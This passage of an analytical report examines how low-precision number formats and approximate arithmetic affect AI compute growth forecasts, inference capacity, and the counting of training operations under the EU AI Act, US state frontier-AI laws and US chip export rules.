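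Complex instructions also offer little further gain. Instruction overhead has fallen from 95% of an operation's energy to 16%, so eliminating the rest would raise efficiency by less than 20%. Together, formats and complex instructions supplied 77% of Dally's total gain. Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs are close to their limits.

The main objection is that chip makers have used up individual gains before and found others. Dally's chart begins with 16-bit arithmetic, followed by Tensor Cores, 8-bit integers, sparsity and FP8, each a one-time gain. His list of future directions includes skipping more zeros, using memory more efficiently and stacking memory in three dimensions.

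Recent data on inference support this objection. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that measures inference hardware by its memory and communication between chips as well as its arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The ratio of these growth factors is 1.8, which is more than the central estimate for all the remaining gains from arithmetic.

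NVIDIA reports an even larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro running at 160 tokens per second per user, where its Vera Rubin racks produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks. A Rubin chip's peak FP4 rate is only 2.6 times that of a B300, so most of the gain must come from something other than the higher peak rate. The comparison probably also uses a speed that GB300 racks struggle to reach.

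Forecasters have little reason to lower their estimates for whole systems just because few lower-precision number formats remain to adopt. They should expect uneven progress, though. From 2023 to mid-2024, chip performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

### Converting a gain into time

A one-off gain is worth as much as the time that ordinary growth would take to produce it:

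years = ln(gain) / ln(annual growth factor)

A twofold gain equals 2.3 years of chip improvement at 36% a year (ln 2/ln 1.36 = 0.693/0.307). It equals only about five months (0.43 years) of growth in training compute, which increases fivefold a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth rate is four- to sixfold, which gives a range of 4.6 to 6 months.

The table applies the formula to the low, central and high estimates of the remaining gain. Total growth is fivefold a year for training and 3.4-fold a year for inference. The inference figure comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which forecasts growth in the world's inference capacity.

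| Task and baseline | Gain (low / central / high) | Months of chip progress at fixed precision | Months of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from FP8 | 1.04 / 1.2 / 2.0 | 2 / 7 / 27 | 0.3 / 1.4 / 5.2 |
| Training, from FP4 | 1.05 / 1.2 / 1.8 | 2 / 7 / 23 | 0.4 / 1.4 / 4.4 |
| Inference, from FP8 | 1.07 / 1.4 / 2.0 | 3 / 13 / 27 | 0.7 / 3.3 / 6.8 |
| Inference, from FP4 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.6 | 0 / 4 / 18 | 0 / 0.9 / 4.6 |

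The column on chip progress is useful for hardware questions, such as how long an export restriction on newer chips would hold a developer back. The last column applies to forecasts of when someone will train a model of a given size, and there the central training gain moves the date by about six weeks.

These gains would equal more months of compute growth if that growth slowed. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a twofold gain would equal six and a half months of growth. Epoch AI also points out that growth could slow further once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, because they could then expand only as fast as chip production. New computing capacity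 is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain would equal nine months of growth, and the central training gain would equal two and a half months.

Even a gain that barely changes a forecast can be worth a lot of money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If all of that spending bought 20% more useful work, the extra work would be worth about $8 billion a year.

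### How long adoption takes

Developers have taken years to adopt new number formats after chips first supported them. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) searched the technical reports and code of 837 notable AI models and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 each gained some users in the first two years, reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard around 2028 and 4-bit training to follow, if developers could keep it stable.

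FP8 adoption seems to be ahead of that schedule at the labs that use most of the compute. Epoch AI now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at major labs. Both findings can be right because the 2025 study counted models rather than compute, and many leading developers don't publish their training formats. Early adopters also tend to train unusually large models. For a compute forecast, when a few large labs switch matters more than when most models do.

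Four-bit training is at an earlier stage. In late 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* found no evidence that US labs were using FP4 for training at scale, but said some might start in 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models have since shown that 4-bit training works at large scale, but NVIDIA has an unusually strong reason to use its own format. DeepSeek still multiplied in FP8 when it trained DeepSeek-V4.

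The GB200 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024. If 4-bit training follows the earlier pattern, half of new models would use it by around the end of 2027, and it would become the default by the end of 2029. A forecaster could therefore spread the training gain over several years. Spread over four years, the central estimate of the gain would raise annual compute growth from 5-fold to 5.2-fold, and the high estimate would raise it to 5.9-fold. Both rates are within the current uncertainty, so the effect would be hard to see in the trend.

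Inference has moved to 4-bit formats faster than training has, because developers can round a finished model without risking a long training run. Huang and colleagues report that rounding the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 85 to 84 and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 89 to 91. Several large open models now come with 4-bit weights, so forecasters should usually start from the FP4 baseline for inference.

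### Forecasts that depend on running many AI systems

Some forecasts depend less on the largest training run than on how many copies of a model can work at once, for example as programmers or researchers. That number is the total tokens per second the available chips can produce, divided by the tokens per second each copy needs.

Epoch AI's inference forecast supplies figures for such a calculation. It covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters. The weights use 4 bits, while attention and the KV cache use 8. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to match 111 real test runs, which gave the results below. The number of copies assumes each runs at 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed the forecast allows.

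| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies running at once | With a 1.1-fold gain | With a 1.6-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 630 million | 910 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 190 million | 270 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 16 million | 23 million |

Prompt length changes the number of copies 40-fold, while more efficient arithmetic changes it at most 1.6-fold. A forecaster who has to guess how much text each AI worker reads can ignore the number format until they have a better estimate.

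The gain also depends on whether arithmetic or memory reads limit the chips. In Epoch AI's model, a rack computes one batch's prefill while it reads memory for another batch's decode, so the slower task sets the total time. Before the adjustment to real tests, arithmetic became the limit above about 870 simultaneous users per 72-chip rack for 8,000-token prompts, and above about 130 for 25,000-token prompts. Faster multiplication could therefore raise a rack's total output only above these thresholds, and a 4-bit cache could raise it only below them.

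Growing demand may quickly absorb any efficiency gain. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples each year. A 1.1-fold gain would offset about one month of that increase, and a 1.6-fold gain about five months.

A forecaster can also work from prices, but must again avoid double counting. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a frontier model falls 5- to 10-fold a year. These prices already reflect every past move to shorter formats, as well as smaller models, better chips and competition. The central estimate of the inference gain from FP8, 1.4-fold, equals about two months of that decline, and part of the gain has probably already happened.

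More efficient inference could matter more in forecasts where AI systems speed up AI research, because each gain then helps to produce the next. The effect depends on how much research output rises when the same hardware can run more copies of these systems. If output grew in proportion to the number of copies, a 1.1-fold efficiency gain would raise output by 10%. If it grew with the square root of that number, because the copies duplicated each other's work or had to wait for experiments, output would rise by about 5%.

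## Checking compute thresholds in law

Compute also determines which models and chips some laws cover. Thresholds in the EU and three US states are based on the number of operations used to train a model. US export rules instead depend on a chip's peak speed and the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. More efficient arithmetic therefore affects the two kinds of rule differently.

### The current training thresholds

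The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's provider then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model, protecting it against cyberattacks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

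The state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model almost identically to California's law. All three states reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

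All these laws count compute beyond the first training run. The state laws also count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even discarded samples. Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that the new one learned to imitate.

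### What counts as one operation

The export rules use a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operation rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula. The table shows how each kind of rule would treat approximate arithmetic.

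| Question | EU AI Act | State laws | Export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Operations performed | Operations performed | Peak capacity |
| How much does a 4-bit operation count? | As much as a 16-bit one | As much as a 16-bit one | A quarter as much |
| Do integer operations count? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Does adding logarithms count? | Probably | Yes, as an integer operation | Yes, as a multiplication |
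| Does a slightly wrong product count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the EU addresses precision directly. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision. The state laws don't mention precision, so on a plain reading every operation counts once.

The EU AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer who trained a model mostly with integer arithmetic could argue that few of the operations count. The Commission's guidelines refer to "all operations", which suggests that the Commission would disagree, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

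Logarithmic numbers probably count as floating-point numbers under the EU AI Act. The Act describes floating-point numbers as integers scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base. A logarithmic number arguably fits this description because it is 1 or −1 multiplied by a power of a fixed base.

None of the texts requires a multiplication to give an exact result. Such a requirement would make little sense, since ordinary floating-point hardware also rounds its results.

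Counting the steps in a circuit can still give a different answer from counting the multiplications in the model. A chip that multiplies with logarithms replaces each multiplication with an addition and then adds the result to the total, so it still performs two operations. But with ternary weights (−1, 0 or +1), a chip without multipliers would need one operation per weight instead of two in the forward pass and when it sends gradients back to the previous layer. The weight gradients would still take two, because they don't involve the weights. The total would fall from 6 operations per parameter per token to 4, so a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula would count as 10²⁵.

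The formula 6 × parameters × tokens avoids this problem because it gives the same total for every number format and kind of multiplier. The guidelines recommend it for some dense language models but also accept other methods.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra and the EU line

By this formula, pre-training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third below the EU line.

That figure uses only the 55 billion active parameters. The guidelines define the parameter count in the formula as the model's total parameters, which is correct for dense models. Using Ultra's total of 550 billion would give 6.6 × 10²⁵, far above the threshold.

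Pre-training is also only part of the cumulative count. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA then extended the model's context to 1 million tokens, fine-tuned it, applied reinforcement learning and had it learn from more than ten specialised teacher models. The guidelines exclude the compute for training the teachers but include most of the rest. For the total to reach 10²⁵ operations, these later stages would have had to use 3.4 × 10²⁴, about half as many as pre-training and equivalent to training on another 10 trillion tokens.

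The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. A provider whose model took 10²⁵ operations could therefore report as few as 7.7 × 10²⁴ and stay within the margin. Ultra's pre-training figure would be below the threshold even if the true number were 30% higher.

### How a number format can distort the count

Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilization

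This method depends on the number format, because the peak rate and the utilization must refer to the same format. Suppose a model trains in NVFP4 for 1.5 million chip-hours on B200 chips, at the 1,850 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA measured.

| Peak rate used | Utilization used | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 (9,000 TFLOP/s) | 21%, measured in NVFP4 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| FP4 (9,000 TFLOP/s) | 50%, assumed | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
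| BF16 (2,250 TFLOP/s) | 52%, measured in BF16 | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |

The second and third estimates are well outside the 30% margin. The second is an easy mistake to make, because the European Commission assumes 50% utilization in its examples, which is reasonable for older chips running in 16 bits. If Ultra had trained at the same speed, the mistake would have put its pre-training at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold.

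Mixed formats make the hardware method even harder to apply, because a "4-bit" run also performs many operations in 16 bits and so has no single peak rate. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU on how to measure training compute, compares the hardware method with one based on parameters and discusses the need for standard methods. For low-precision training, the simplest standard would be to count the model's multiplications and additions and use chip-hours only as a check.

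### What it takes to reach a threshold

Number formats with fewer bits reduce the chip-hours needed to reach a threshold. The table uses the speeds that NVIDIA measured on B200 chips with 8-billion-parameter models. Large runs spend more time on communication between chips, so they would probably need more chip-hours than the table shows.

| Format | Chip-hours for 10²⁵ operations | Time on 2,000 chips | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations |
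|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.4 million | 50 days | 24 million |
| MXFP8 | 1.8 million | 38 days | 18 million |
| NVFP4 | 1.5 million | 31 days | 15 million |

A developer with 2,000 chips and one month could reach the EU compute threshold in NVFP4, but would get only about 60% of the way in BF16. Compared with MXFP8, which is closer to what large developers already use, NVFP4 saves only 17% of the chip-hours. Chip performance per dollar already improves by about that much every five or six months.

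The threshold still corresponds to roughly the same capability, because approximate arithmetic hardly changes how many operations are needed to reach it. If anything, the number rises slightly. In AMD's test, a 4-bit model needed 8–9% more tokens than an 8-bit model to reach the same quality. At that rate, an 8-bit model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations would fall just below the EU threshold, while an equally good 4-bit model would need about 10.3 × 10²⁴ and fall just above it. Counting operations is therefore slightly stricter on 4-bit training, but the difference is smaller than the permitted error.

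The main effect of cheaper computation is that more developers cross the threshold. This is a problem if the law is meant only for the few leading developers, because a fixed threshold will gradually cover too many others. But if any model trained with 10²⁵ operations needs oversight, the law should cover everyone who trains one, however little it costs.

Methods that need fewer operations for the same capability are a bigger threat to compute thresholds, because they let capable models stay below the threshold. If a better training method cut the operations needed by two-thirds, a model that used to take 2 × 10²⁵ would take only 0.67 × 10²⁵ and no longer fall under the EU's presumption. Better algorithms and data can reduce the count this way, as can hardware that skips some operations, if the provider counts only the operations the hardware performs.

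Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, has the same effect. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that developers could avoid SB 53 by training a large model and distilling it into a small one that falls below the threshold. Curl suggests that California may need to include the larger model's compute, whereas the EU guidelines exclude it.

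### Scoring chips for export

Total processing performance uses the peak rate in trillions of operations per second. If the two inputs to a multiplication differ in bit length, the longer one counts. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts. The rate must be dense, so chip makers can't use the higher sparse figures, and regulators don't have to estimate utilization.

On a B200, the three formats give exactly the same score:

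- 16 bits: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000
- 8 bits: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- 4 bits: 9,000 × 4 = 36,000

This is 7.5 times the score of 4,800 at which the strictest category of controls begins. Other chips are less balanced.

| Chip | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

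The strictest category also includes chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. This covers small but efficient chips that a buyer could combine. A chip of 270 square millimetres reaches that density at a score of about 1,600.

In January 2026, the United States relaxed its policy on chip exports to China and Macau. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case, rather than presuming they will refuse a licence, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the same arithmetic rates as the H100, meets both limits, and the B200 meets neither. Exporters must also meet other conditions, including limiting a chip's shipments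 to China and Macau to half of its US sales and having an independent US laboratory test the chips. A later rule, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), moved a deadline for chip designers but left the scoring formula unchanged.

A logarithmic chip can't easily avoid the formula, because the formula covers any chip that computes A × B + C and uses the rate the maker advertises. Tensordyne's specifications for its Napier rack work out to about 2,100 TFLOP/s per chip in FP8, a score of roughly 16,900. A high enough 16-bit rate would raise that score. The score and the chip's memory bandwidth of 4.7 terabytes per second are both below the January limits, but the new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and Napier wasn't.

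### Gains that the chip score misses

Weighting by bit length counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which greatly understates its value for training. In Hu's tests, 4-bit runs in NVFP4 would have needed about 1.2 to 1.35 times the compute to match BF16, so each 4-bit operation did about 74% to 83% of the work of a 16-bit one. Per unit of score, the 4-bit operations therefore did about three times as much useful work as 16-bit ones.

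A chip designer could exploit this by adding 4-bit circuits. A chip that performs just under 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores just under 4,800, and adding circuits for just under 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second would leave its score unchanged. On the B200, whose 4-bit rate is also four times its 16-bit rate, training in NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast as in BF16, before any adjustment for lost accuracy. The January policy is less exposed to such redesigns because it excludes chips that weren't yet on sale.

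The score can also exaggerate a gain. The B300 scores 1.5 times as high as the B200, but its extra FP4 speed alone would make training only 1.07 times as fast, based on the time budget for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Mixed formats also distort the score. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations a third more efficiently than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. If that made a B200-like chip a third faster, it would run the mixed format at 6,000 TFLOP/s. The formula uses the bit length of the longer input, so multiplying by 8 would give a score of 48,000, although the chip would be no faster in any of its existing formats.

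Approximate multipliers raise the score only if they increase the peak rate. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre chip scores 3,000, and smaller multipliers let the designer fit 1.7 times as much arithmetic hardware in the same area. The score rises to 5,100 and the performance density rises from 3.8 to 6.4, so the chip moves into the strictest category. If the designer used the same multipliers only to save energy, the score would stay at 3,000, even though the buyer could run more chips on the same power supply.

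The legal limit on memory bandwidth restricts decode speed, but it has a similar gap. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights can give a single user up to four times as many tokens per second without changing the bandwidth that the law measures.

### Adjusting the count for precision

Lawmakers could copy the export formula and weight training operations by bit length. The argument for this is that some low-precision operations contribute less to training. For example, one early 4-bit integer method would need 13 times the compute to match its baseline, but an unweighted count treats each of its operations as equal to a higher-precision one.

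For current 4-bit training, though, weighting operations by bit length would create a large loophole. If a 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of an operation, a developer could perform 4 × 10²⁵ of them before reaching the EU threshold. This would take about 6 million chip-hours on B200 chips, while a developer using BF16 would reach the threshold after 2.4 million. The model trained in 4 bits would probably be much more capable.

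Counting operations equally, whatever their format, is the better rule unless much less accurate formats become common. Weights based on measured accuracy would be fairer, but they depend on the training recipe, the model's size and the scaling law used for the conversion. Outsiders would also struggle to check them, because many developers don't publish which format each layer used. For the best 4-bit methods, the correction is below or close to the EU's 30% margin, so it would add a lot of work for little benefit.

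### Revising the threshold regularly

Regular revision is the most widely supported remedy. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York and Illinois will publish annual reports that can include recommended changes, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether the state keeps the definition up to date.

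In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

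Raising the compute threshold keeps the law focused on the leading developers, but it also exempts models as capable as those the law used to cover. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Frequent changes to the threshold also make it harder for developers to plan training runs that take months.

More efficient arithmetic is a weak reason to raise a compute threshold. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier falls tenfold behind in about 17 months. Under the central estimate, the remaining gain from arithmetic would shorten that time by only about six weeks.

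### Testing cost or revenue

New York's original law combined an operation count with a cost test. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also covered distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distillation. The amended law replaced this definition with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

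A cost test exempts small developers, but it becomes weaker as arithmetic gets cheaper. If a B200 cost $5 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $119 million in BF16 and $75 million in NVFP4. A developer with only one such run would exceed the $100 million threshold if it trained in BF16, but not if it trained a similarly capable model in NVFP4. Costs also depend on rental contracts and on how a company accounts for chips it owns.

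Covering any model that meets either test would solve part of this problem. A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly would cover any model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations or costs more than $100 million in compute, so a model above the operation threshold would still be covered even if cheaper arithmetic brought its cost below $100 million.

A revenue test doesn't depend on arithmetic. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will reach 10²⁶ operations, but the states' $500 million revenue test will exempt them from the heaviest duties. They must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so a small provider that exceeds its compute threshold takes on the additional duties.

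Revenue is a poor indicator of risk, however. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales would escape the heaviest duties. Curl points out that a large company in another industry, such as Airbnb, could technically face them if it fine-tuned a large enough open model for customer service, because the base model's compute might count. Curl proposes limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

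### Testing capabilities directly

Capability tests measure a model's dangerous abilities, which are the ultimate concern of these laws. Using them would bring a dangerous model under the law even if its training took few operations, and could exempt a harmless one that took many, whatever arithmetic was used. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can contest the classification. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, is among the experts who want a revised threshold that providers can rebut.

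The main difficulty is that developers can estimate operations before training starts, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The tests are also immature. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and it calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to its criteria for designating models.

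Regulators can still use an operation count as an early filter, then use capability tests to decide which duties apply once the model exists. They would need a lower threshold or a separate way to find capable models that took few operations to train, because those models would otherwise not be selected for testing.
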